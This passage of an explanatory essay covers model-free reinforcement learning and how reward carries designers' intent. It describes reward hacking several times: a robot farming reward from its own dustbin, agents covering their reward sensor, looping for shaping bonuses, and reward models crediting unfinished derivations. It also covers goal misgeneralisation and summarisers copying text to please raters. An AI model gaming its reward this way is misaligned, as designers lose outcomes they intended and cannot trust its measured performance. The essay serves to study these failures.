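# Reward as the channel for human intent in model-free reinforcement learning

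## What is a model-free agent, and what does it mean to give it an intention?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs and walking robots, and companies now use it in the later training of the language models behind chatbots. A model-free agent learns directly from experience, without working out in advance what its actions will do. In the textbook case, nobody explains the task to such an agent. The designers write a rule for assigning reward and hope that whatever earns a lot of reward is also what they wanted.

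### A cleaning robot in three rooms

A small cleaning robot works in a flat where the hall, kitchen and study lie in a row, and there are crumbs on the study floor. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, which here means the room it is in and which floors are dirty. Its *actions* are to move left, move right or vacuum. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the reward, which the designers have set to +1 when the vacuum picks up crumbs and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one bounded run of the task, after which a simulator returns the robot to the hall and puts fresh crumbs in the study. The robot's *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each state. In deep learning, the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights θ.

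What the robot should maximise is not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

Here $R_{t+k}$ is the reward the robot receives k steps after time t, and the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the robot goes right, right, vacuum, its rewards are 0, 0, 1 and its return from the start is 0.81. If it first spends two extra steps in the hall, the return drops to about 0.66. The designers' choice of γ therefore favors speed, even though they never specified it explicitly. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so every action from the hall has a return of 0.

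This is a toy version of a Markov decision process, the formalism that Sutton and Barto set out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. Their example is a robot that collects empty cans. It gets +1 per can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it, which amounts to a judgement that one rescue cancels out three cans. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. That includes the robot's own motors and sensors, as well as the computation of the reward, even when the chip that does it is inside the robot's body.

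### Two ways to learn without a model

One family of model-free methods learns values. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it nudges the estimate:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

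The bracketed term is the reward plus the best estimate available from the new state, minus what the agent had expected. The step size α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to its old estimate.

Suppose the robot starts with every estimate at zero, α is 0.5, and it happens to perform the right sequence three times. In the first episode, only the estimate for vacuuming in the dirty study changes, from 0 to 0.5. In the second, the estimate for moving right from the kitchen rises to 0.225, because that move leads to the study, where vacuuming now has a positive estimate. In the third, the estimate for moving right from the hall rises to about 0.10. The reward thus affects the estimates for earlier actions one step at a time, and with enough practice the three estimates settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The robot usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks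 one at random so that it keeps exploring.

The other family skips the table of values and adjusts the policy itself. Its ancestor is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction to shift the network's weights to make the action just taken more probable in that state. The return multiplies this term, so a high return shifts the weights a long way in that direction and a negative return shifts them the opposite way.

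An agent can improve its policy without a model, even though the return depends on how the world responds. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the short proof. The goal is to maximise the average return over whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum of policy terms and environment terms. The environment terms do not contain the policy's parameters, θ, so their derivative with respect to θ is zero. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from the policy's own probabilities, which it knows, and the return, which it has just observed.

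Plain REINFORCE is noisy. *Policy Gradients*, a 2026 lecture from Stanford's CS 224R, gives the example of a simulated humanoid rewarded for forward speed. In one batch of attempts, it falls forwards, stumbles forwards, walks, and runs. All four returns are positive, so the update makes all four attempts more likely, including the fall. If we subtract a baseline, such as the batch's average return, from each return, the update makes worse-than-average attempts less likely. The result measures how much better an action turned out than was typical, which researchers call the *advantage*.

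The methods in use today are refinements of this. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, 2017) usually takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict returns. It also takes the ratio of the new policy's probability for each action to the old policy's and clips it to a band around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2, which leaves little to gain from moving the policy further on one batch of experience. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, 2024) drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

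### How a planner differs

Now give the robot a floor plan and a rule for how vacuuming changes a floor. It has a *world model*, and it can work out before moving that right, right, vacuum ends in a clean study. It chooses by predicting the consequences of different plans and scoring the predicted outcomes. (Where that scoring comes from is a question of its own.)

The two agents respond differently when their owners' wishes change. Suppose a baby now sleeps in the study and the owners want no vacuuming there. They can change how the planner scores outcomes, and its next plan will keep the robot out. The Q-learner has only its table, where the value of vacuuming in the study is close to 1. Unless someone edits the table by hand, that value won't change until the robot vacuums in the study and receives a lower reward.

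### The reward hypothesis

The whole approach assumes what Richard Sutton called the *reward hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, we can describe any goal as maximising the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward.

Nearly every word there adds an assumption. *Scalar* means a single number, so crumbs in the study and a broken vase must be weighed against each other on one scale, as cans and rescues are for the can robot. *Cumulative sum* means that good and bad moments are added together. *Expected value* means that only the average over chance outcomes matters, so a certain reward of 1 is as good as an even chance of 2 or nothing. The agent also *receives* the number rather than choosing it.

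The reward hypothesis is about what reward could express. It does not imply that designers will find the right reward function, or that an agent trained on it will end up with the goal they had in mind. The hypothesis is also true only for preferences that meet certain conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out.

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding the agent for what you want achieved, not for following your ideas about how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning. If it is also rewarded for taking pieces, it may learn to take them even when that loses the game.

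### What the designers want, what they write, what the agent learns

The phrase "giving the robot an intention" conflates what the designers want, the reward function they write, and what the trained agent ends up pursuing.

*Intent* is what the designers or users want the agent to do and to avoid, whether or not they have written it down. For the robot, that means clean floors, an intact vase, an unharmed cat and no noise at three in the morning. People don't think of most of these requirements until something goes wrong. The reward function is one line of code that gives the robot +1 per pick-up. The *learned goal* is whatever the trained policy steers towards, including in situations it never met in training.

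The literature on the reward hypothesis keeps the person and the learner separate for the same reason. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) uses two characters, Alice, a designer, and Bob, a learner. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does. For example, Alice may care about a vase that Bob's sensors cannot detect.

The robot could learn to tip over its own dustbin and vacuum up the contents repeatedly, earning +1 each time. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, describes two cases from earlier research, a bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that got stuck in a loop of rewards instead of completing its task.

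An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a perfectly good reward function. In training, the crumbs were always in the study, so a robot that learned to find crumbs would have earned exactly the same reward in every episode as one that learned to go to the study and vacuum. If the crumbs are in the kitchen instead, the robot that learned to go to the study will roll past them. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent competently pursues a goal in new situations that coincided with the intended one only in training.

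An agent can also miss the intention because it has not yet learned the intended behavior. In another batch from Stanford CS 224R's example, the humanoid makes five attempts: it falls backwards, falls forwards, stands still, takes a small step forward and then falls backwards, and takes a large step back followed by a small one forwards. Walking would earn more reward for forward speed than falling, but the robot never walks in this batch, so the update makes falling forwards more likely.

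In the REINFORCE formula, the return multiplies the changes to the weights. Nothing in the formula requires the finished network to represent reward, let alone seek it, and once training is over there may be no reward left to receive. Textbooks often say that the agent learns to maximise its reward, which is accurate about the algorithm's aim but assumes too much about what the trained agent wants.

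### Model-free learning in language models

These methods are now used most prominently in the reinforcement learning stage of language model training, where policy gradients dominate. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) calls them the most common choice, and *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a PPO-style objective as the basis of modern training pipelines. One exception is Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a policy gradient. Shen and colleagues place it outside the policy-gradient family.

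The terms used for the robot also apply to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) defines the next state as the old text plus the new token, which makes the environment almost trivial. An episode is typically one response, though it can also be a long run of tool use. The reward comes from a model of human preferences or from a *verifier*, a program or model that checks the output.

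The robot began with a table of zeros, but a language model comes to this stage already *pretrained* on an enormous amount of human writing, so some next words are already much more likely than others. That may be why fairly simple algorithms work well on it. Carrino and colleagues trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. They then removed PPO's ratio and clipping from GRPO, which leaves something close to REINFORCE with the group average as baseline. On five English mathematics benchmarks, their largest model averaged 38.3% this way, against 37.3% with full GRPO. The other two models also did slightly better with the simpler method, although one of them did worse on Chinese benchmarks. The comparison within the group was still necessary. When trained on the raw reward, the largest model averaged 30.9%,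 below the 32.8% it had scored before any of this training. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold at the scale of commercial systems.

A pretrained network also encodes a good deal about how the world works and what people tend to want. It can still be called model-free because the term describes only the algorithm that trains it.

That complicates the idea that designers communicate their wishes through reward. Sutton and Barto mention in a footnote that knowledge about how to do a task belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. Taylor points out that people also choose the available actions, the state variables and the simulator. Each of these is a possible *channel*, a part of the training setup through which information about intent can reach the agent. When is reward the only channel through which a model-free agent learns what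 to value? When it isn't, what carries the intent instead? And does the answer make writing reward functions more or less central to AI safety?

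## Why does a model-free learner depend on reward for everything it values?

The update rules for Q-learning and REINFORCE use only the states the robot visited, the actions it took, the rewards it received, and its previous weights or estimates. The designers' wishes can therefore affect the finished robot only through one of these inputs, and in the textbook case the designers adjust only the reward. Four thought experiments with the cleaning robot show the consequences. In each, the robot starts out knowing nothing and learns from its own trials.

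### Switching the reward off

If the reward is 0 everywhere, even for picking up crumbs, and the Q-learning robot starts with every estimate at zero, the bracketed term in its update is always 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0. The estimates are still zero after a million episodes. If they start at random values instead, each update pulls one of them towards 0.9 times another, and with enough practice they all shrink to zero. Any preferences the robot has along the way come from the random start.

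Stanford CS 224R compares the REINFORCE update to imitation learning, which makes the actions in a set of recordings more probable. In REINFORCE, the recordings are the agent's own attempts, and the return from each attempt multiplies its whole update. If every return is zero, the policy's weights don't change.

A constant return does no better than zero. If every attempt earns 5, individual updates are noisy but their average is zero, and GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, gives every answer an advantage of exactly zero. (A constant reward *per step* is different if episodes vary in length, because the agent can then earn more by making them longer or shorter.)

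*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) includes a test case like this. A robot stands among apple trees, next to a basket, and its designers specified a reward of zero. Every policy is optimal, so whether the robot picks any apples is arbitrary.

### Reversing the sign

If the designers change the cleaning robot's reward for picking up crumbs from +1 to −1, REINFORCE makes exactly the opposite change to the weights for any given batch of attempts. The Q-learner's estimate for vacuuming in the dirty study falls to −0.5 after the first try and −0.75 after the second, while its estimate for idling in the hall stays at 0. With either method, the robot learns to leave crumbs alone.

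AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, should become extremely good at losing if it is trained with a reward of −1 for winning and +1 for losing. But AlphaZero is a planner, because it searches ahead using the rules of the game, so the strict version of the argument needs a player that doesn't search. Such players exist even for difficult board games, as the title of *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) indicates, but a more direct experiment on changing the reward used a much simpler game.

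Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to play Pong against each other. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network, and received only the screen image and its reward. Under the usual scoring, an agent got +1 for putting the ball past its opponent and −1 for missing it, and the two became decent opponents who served quickly. The researchers then changed only the +1, to −1, so that both agents lost a point whenever the ball went out. With the same learning algorithm, the agents now cooperated to keep long rallies going, mostly hitting the ball straight across and avoiding the walls. In some rallies, both paddles settled at the top edge of the screen and passed the ball horizontally between them.

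A complete flip once happened by accident, to a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a model to continue stories cheerfully. The reward came from a second model trained on human ratings, together with a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting too far from the pretrained model's way of writing. The ideal policy under such a scheme has a simple form:

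$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here ρ is the pretrained model, r is the reward for continuing text x with y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If r is zero everywhere, the formula gives the pretrained model. Suppose β is 1 and two continuations are equally likely under ρ, but one has a reward of 1 and the other −1. The trained model should be about 7.4 times as likely to produce the first as the second. If the sign of r is reversed, the second should be more likely by the same factor.

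During the experiments, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural English. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

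### Two designers, one reward function

Suppose two designers are each training a robot. One wants a clean room. The other is filming an advertisement for the robot's dirt sensor and only wants the sensor's light to turn green. Both write the same reward function, +1 when the sensor reads "clean", and use the same simulator and random seed.

Suppose two designers want different behavior but train identical robots with the same reward function, environment and random seed. The robots take the same first action and receive the same first reward, so they get the same first update and take the same second action. This continues throughout training, so they end up with identical weights. With different seeds, the robots may differ, but only by chance. If both learn to drape a cloth over the sensor that measures their reward, the first designer will see this as reward hacking, while the second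 will have the behavior they wanted for an advertisement.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalised this as a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They separate the true reward, which reflects what the designers intended, from the observed reward, which the agent receives after any sensor faults, bugs and misjudgements. For any world in which true rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can construct a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the errors are adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent then has the same experiences with the same probabilities in both worlds. But the two true rewards in each state add up to 1, so the agent's true totals over ten steps add up to 10, and if it scores 8 in one world it scores 2 in the other.

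No agent can therefore do well in every world. *Regret* is how far an agent's true reward falls short of what the best policy for that world would have earned. If every kind of reward error is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum. The robot might treat the shower reward as an error and bake cakes instead, but its observations are equally consistent with the cake reward being the error and the shower reward being genuine.

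The theorem describes the worst case, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsurprising. If any error is possible, observed reward has no particular connection to true reward, whereas most designers write reward functions that bear some relation to what they want. The proof also covers every agent that chooses its actions from its history of observations and rewards, including one with a world model. No such agent, however capable, can tell the two designers apart, because the reward is its only evidence about them.

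### The parts of the reward function that never came up

Suppose a more careful colleague adds a penalty of −100 for pushing a flowerpot off the balcony to the original reward function. The simulator has no balcony, so the penalty never applies, and training produces the same robot with or without it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that if two reward functions differ only on transitions the agent cannot reach, they give the same return on every trajectory that can occur. No amount of data about returns could therefore distinguish them. In a single training run, the reward for a transition that the agent could have reached but never tried also has no influence on what it learns. Penalties for rare disasters are especially likely to have no effect, because if the disaster never happens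 in training, the weights end up as they would have without the penalty.

The argument assumes that the learner can sample the reward function but not read it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that this is normally the case. The agent can query the function for the reward in its current situation, but it can't see the structure the programmer had in mind. They add that there is little reason for this, because somebody had to program the reward function and could give the agent the code.

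A reward machine is a small diagram of a task's stages. If the task is to bring coffee to an office, the machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the agent picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office without stepping on any decorations. The agent keeps track of its current stage and can reuse a single step of experience to work out what reward the same step would have brought at another stage. Researchers are still developing the idea, for instance in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026). In *Model-free Policy Learning with Reward Gradients* (2022), Lan, Tosatto and colleagues use the gradient of the reward function, which indicates how the reward would change if the agent's action were slightly different. When the function is unknown, they train a network to approximate it.

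These learners are still model-free, so the fourth thought experiment describes common practice and doesn't follow from the definition. The third holds even when the agent can read the code, because the two designers wrote the same code.

### The general argument

All this has a compact form in information theory. Write D for what the designers want, R for the reward function, E for the complete record of the agent's experience in training, and W for the final weights. In the textbook case these form a chain:

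$$D \to R \to E \to W$$

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The designers' wishes affect the reward function, the reward function affects what the agent experiences, and that experience, along with some randomness unrelated to the designers, determines the weights.

The *mutual information* I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much learning X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. For a chain like this one, a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality gives

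$$I(D;W) \le I(D;E) \le I(D;R)$$

The weights hold no more information about the designers' wishes than the experience does, and the experience holds no more than the reward function. The proof takes a couple of lines. There are two ways to add up what R and W together reveal about D, and they must agree:

$$I(D;R) + I(D;W \mid R) = I(D;W) + I(D;R \mid W)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because once we know the reward function, the weights give no further information about the designers. The last term on the right can't be negative. So I(D;W) is at most I(D;R), and the same reasoning applies to the other links.

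Suppose there are four equally common kinds of designer. Each wants either a clean room or a green light, and each either cares about a vase or doesn't. Identifying a designer's kind takes 2 bits. All four kinds give a reward of +1 for a reading of "clean", and those who care about the vase add a penalty for breaking it. From the reward function, we could therefore learn only whether the designer cares about the vase, which is 1 bit. If the simulator contains no vase, we get 0 bits from the robot's experience or its weights.

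Skalse and colleagues prove a version without probabilities, which shows that later processing can't restore a distinction lost in an earlier step. For example, if two reward functions lead to the same Q-values, anything computed from those Q-values alone is also the same for both.

The inequality limits only how much information the weights can hold about the designers' wishes. The weights can still hold a great deal about the world, such as where the study is or how a ball bounces. The inequality also doesn't rule out good behavior by luck. A robot whose random starting weights happen to steer it around vases will please designers who care about vases, but it would avoid the vases whatever its designers wanted. The inequality also doesn't settle whether a trained agent comes to aim at reward itself.

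### Conditions, and how real projects break them

The chain has no arrow from D to E or W that bypasses R. That is a strong assumption. It requires the designers to choose everything else about the training independently of what they want, or at least in a way that reveals nothing about their wishes beyond what the reward function already does:

- The environment. Designers who care about vases will tend to put vases in the simulator.
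- The action set. If they fear for the flowerpots, they can leave out the action that opens the balcony door.
- The starting weights. Stanford CS 224R lists imitation learning and hand-written heuristics, as well as random numbers, as ways to initialise a policy, and language models start from pretraining.
- The data source. The agent may learn from recordings that somebody selected, and not from its own trials.
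- The stopping rule. People watch the agent during training, stop when it behaves well, and throw away the versions that don't. After the sign-flip accident, the researchers suggested letting any of the human raters halt training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

The discount factor belongs on this list too, given that the robot's γ of 0.9 already favored speed.

Real projects usually break several of these conditions at once. Designers usually choose a simulator's rooms and objects with the task in mind, for example. Each broken condition is another channel for intent, so the claim that reward is the only channel holds only in an idealised case. The derivation shows us how to look for the other channels, by looking for anything the designers would have done differently had they wanted something else.

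Research on *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never tries anything itself, shows how much difference a single breach can make. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) carried out the first two thought experiments by replacing the rewards in standard sets of recordings with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained around 16,000 agents across the whole study. In one task, a simulated hopping robot had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often hopped much better than the policy that had produced the recordings, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true rewards.

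The agents could learn with zero reward because offline algorithms are usually pessimistic. They mark down actions that lead to situations missing from the recordings, because the agent has no evidence about what happens there. So the quantity they maximise isn't zero even when the reward is. In the hopping data, a recording stopped when the robot fell, so the long recordings are the ones in which it stayed upright. An agent that tries to remain in familiar situations for as long as possible will therefore try not to fall. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. By stopping each recording at a fall, the people who collected the data had, in effect, already expressed a preference about falling.

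The effect disappears where the recordings lack this slant. For another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, every recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps. Except with recordings made by an expert, agents trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that made the recordings, or than simply copying it. The true reward also mattered more when the recordings contained more varied behavior, because agents then had more ways to stay close to recorded behavior without doing the task. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a similar pattern. With all rewards set to zero or to a constant, many offline algorithms still did surprisingly well on standard benchmarks, but performance dropped a lot in a maze where the agent has to travel to randomly generated locations.

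None of this helps an agent that gathers its own experience, because it gets into situations that no recording would have included. The bias in the data can also conflict with what the user wants, and Li and colleagues warn that in that case even the correct reward won't produce the right behavior.

A breach also only raises the limit on what the weights could contain, and the learner still has to use the information. In the apple test, the basket already held two apples, which is good evidence that someone had been picking them. Shah and colleagues built an algorithm that considers which preferences would have led a person to leave the world in this state, and it harvested the apples even though the specified reward was zero. The algorithm needed to know in advance how the world worked and which features of it might matter. An ordinary Q-learner in the same orchard with the same zero reward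 will end up with a table of zeros, however often it passes the basket.

### Why the agent is indifferent to whatever the reward omits

Suppose the short way to the study runs through a vase, and going around it takes two extra steps. The reward depends only on crumbs. With the earlier figures, the direct route has a return of 0.81 and the detour about 0.66, so training favors the direct route and the vase breaks.

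The robot breaks the vase only because the direct route is shorter. If the two routes were equally long, their returns would be equal, and the robot's choice would depend on the starting values and on accidents of exploration. But exact ties are rare, and when the reward gives something no value, any gain in what the reward does count, however small, outweighs it. This case is easy to fix. A penalty of 0.2 for breaking the vase on the first move lowers the direct route's return to 0.61, and the robot goes around.

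Designers have to think of everything the reward should cover. Shah and colleagues write that this includes what to do and also the "much larger space of what not to do". They suggest that people forget so much of the second part because the world already satisfies those preferences. For example, a vase is intact when the robot arrives, so nobody thinks to mention it. In their tests, a robot that acted optimally for the specified reward did what its user wanted in only one case out of six, the one where the specified reward was the true one. In one of the other cases it walked through a vase on its way to a purple door, and in another it let a toy train run out of power because the reward covered only the robot's own position. These robots planned with a known model of the world, so the failures came from maximising an incomplete reward and not from any particular way of learning.

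An agent can learn to value things that aren't in the reward function, as long as they lead to reward. The cleaning robot's estimate for moving right from the kitchen settled at 0.9, although the move itself earned no reward. If broken china jammed its brushes, the robot would learn to spare the vase, because working brushes lead to reward. It would spare the vase only as long as china jammed the brushes, and a robot trained with sturdier brushes would have no reason to spare it.

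The cooperative Pong players are a mild example of the same indifference. Tampuu and colleagues wanted them to keep the ball in play for as long as possible, but the reward penalised only losing it. The agents learned to rally, but they also learned to delay serving, because they couldn't lose the ball before it was in play.

Human raters leave things out as well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters were told to mark down inaccuracy and redundancy, but the instructions didn't mention copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied from its source and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the habit. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. In a sample of 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the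 news summaries were accurate. Raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. The researchers suspected that raters were mainly checking whether the text matched the source, which is quick to do when the model has copied it. The ratings did not capture the broader notion of quality the researchers had hoped for.

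## How much can a single number tell a learner?

If designers can convey their wishes to an agent only through reward, how well the agent can learn those wishes depends on how much information the reward can carry and how much of that information is correct. We can describe reward, like a telephone line, by its capacity and its error rate. The capacity of reward is the most information it can carry per episode. An error occurs whenever the agent receives a number that the designers wouldn't have given if they had seen everything the agent did.

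### Bits per episode

Suppose the cleaning robot gets a single reward at the end of each episode, 1 if the study is clean and 0 if it isn't. If the robot succeeds with probability p, the average information in that reward, in bits, is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A reward that only marks success or failure gives the learner the most information, an average of 1 bit, when the probability of success p is 0.5. When the robot succeeds 1% of the time, the average is only about 0.08 bits, because the learner could already predict most of the failures.

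Suppose someone records a demonstration of 100 steps, with four possible actions at each step. Each action carries up to 2 bits, so the recording carries up to 200 bits, or fewer if the learner could have guessed some of the moves. A robot that succeeds 1% of the time would need about 2,500 episodes to get 200 bits from pass/fail rewards.

The gap is far wider for language models. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated its size in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and each token carries up to 16 bits at the start of training and perhaps 3 bits by the end. A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit for a whole response, so a response with more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. Some long tasks for AI agents run to a million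 tokens. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning offers a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. Graded rewards could carry more than 1 bit, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tests a practical consequence. It compares ordinary training, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which freezes them and trains a small add-on. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the run carried at most 320,000 bits. Even the smallest add-on had 3 million adjustable numbers, so it should have had enough room for that information, and it matched ordinary training's accuracy.

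Most of those 320,000 bits had little to do with anyone's intentions. The intention was simply that the model give correct answers, and the rewards mainly indicated which of its attempts were correct. Similarly, most of the cleaning robot's rewards help it find the way to the study. If it already knew the way, it could learn much sooner that its designers care about crumbs.

An early experiment with human feedback shows that a person can convey a goal in few bits. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, about 900 times in less than an hour. These choices, which carried at most about 900 bits, took the place of a hand-written reward function. The researchers trained a second network to predict the choices and used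 its predictions as the robot's reward at every step of about 70 hours of simulated practice. The robot received far more than 900 rewards, but by the data-processing inequality they held no more information about the person's wishes than the choices did.

Rewards carry little information, yet they can improve a language model quickly, sometimes within ten training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, suggests that this is because the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern other things, such as the exact wording of a sentence. On this account, a few bits about the task are enough to make a small change to a strong model, but not to teach a model a language from scratch. The essay assumes that the reward is perfectly specified. If it isn't,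 those bits improve the model at something slightly different from what its designers wanted.

A pass/fail reward also doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. A model might solve a problem correctly over thousands of tokens and receive a reward of 0 because it didn't put its answer in the required box. If other attempts did better, the update makes the whole response less likely, including the correct reasoning. Separating the mistake from the rest of the response takes many attempts.

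### Adding rewards along the way

The designers can give the agent more information by rewarding progress, which researchers call *reward shaping*. For example, they could give the cleaning robot a bonus of 0.5 whenever it enters the kitchen from the hall. Suppose an episode ends when the study is clean. With the bonus and γ at 0.9, going straight to the study and vacuuming it has a return of 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. But if the robot goes back and forth between the hall and the kitchen forever, it collects the bonus on every second step, for a return of about 2.63. The bicycle in Taylor's account similarly rode in circles because it earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away.

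Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid such loops in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designers assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For a move from s to s′, the agent gets its usual reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the kitchen's potential is 0.5 and the hall's is 0, entering the kitchen earns 0.45 and going back costs 0.5. The cost comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.45, and the round trip earns nothing. Over a whole episode of T steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out:

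$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the agent does. The shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other form of bonus for moving between states will change the best policy in some environments.

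The ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there, which is 0.81 in the hall, 0.9 in the kitchen and 1 in the dirty study. Every correct move then earns 0, while idling in the hall earns −0.081 and going back from the kitchen earns −0.171. The robot gets immediate feedback on its mistakes, but to choose these potentials its designers must already know how to do the task. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning a great deal, but it adds no information about which goal to pursue.

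Designers often give partial credit without this safeguard. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that partial credit can slow a model's learning. In their simplified setting, the push an answer gets from training is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a half-right answer 30% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the right answer gets a push of 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 and the half-right answer gets 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, about twelve times as much. The model comes to give mostly half-right answers, and progress can then stall for a very long time. In such a case, a reward of 0 for half-right answers would be less accurate but would help the model learn.

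Rewards for individual reasoning steps have a related problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes models that learned to start a correct derivation without finishing it. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, one model wrote only that the absolute value leads to two cases and earned a reward of 0.99.

People who give rewards by hand also try to communicate more through the number than the algorithm can use. In Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), eighteen people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake, using a mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1. They could also attach a reward to a particular object. The robot used Q-learning, which treats a reward as a judgement on what the robot has just done. But many people rewarded objects the robot hadn't used yet, as a hint to pick them up next. Participants also gave more positive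 rewards than negative ones, even early on, when the robot was mostly making mistakes. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to direct the robot's attention, the robot learned faster and failed less often.

### Random errors

A reward can also be wrong. A verifier makes a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* when it rejects a right one. Suppose it does so at random, accepting 20% of wrong answers and rejecting 10% of right ones. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers earn 0.2. Training depends on the difference, 0.7. In general, if FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, the difference is

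$$J = (1 - \text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

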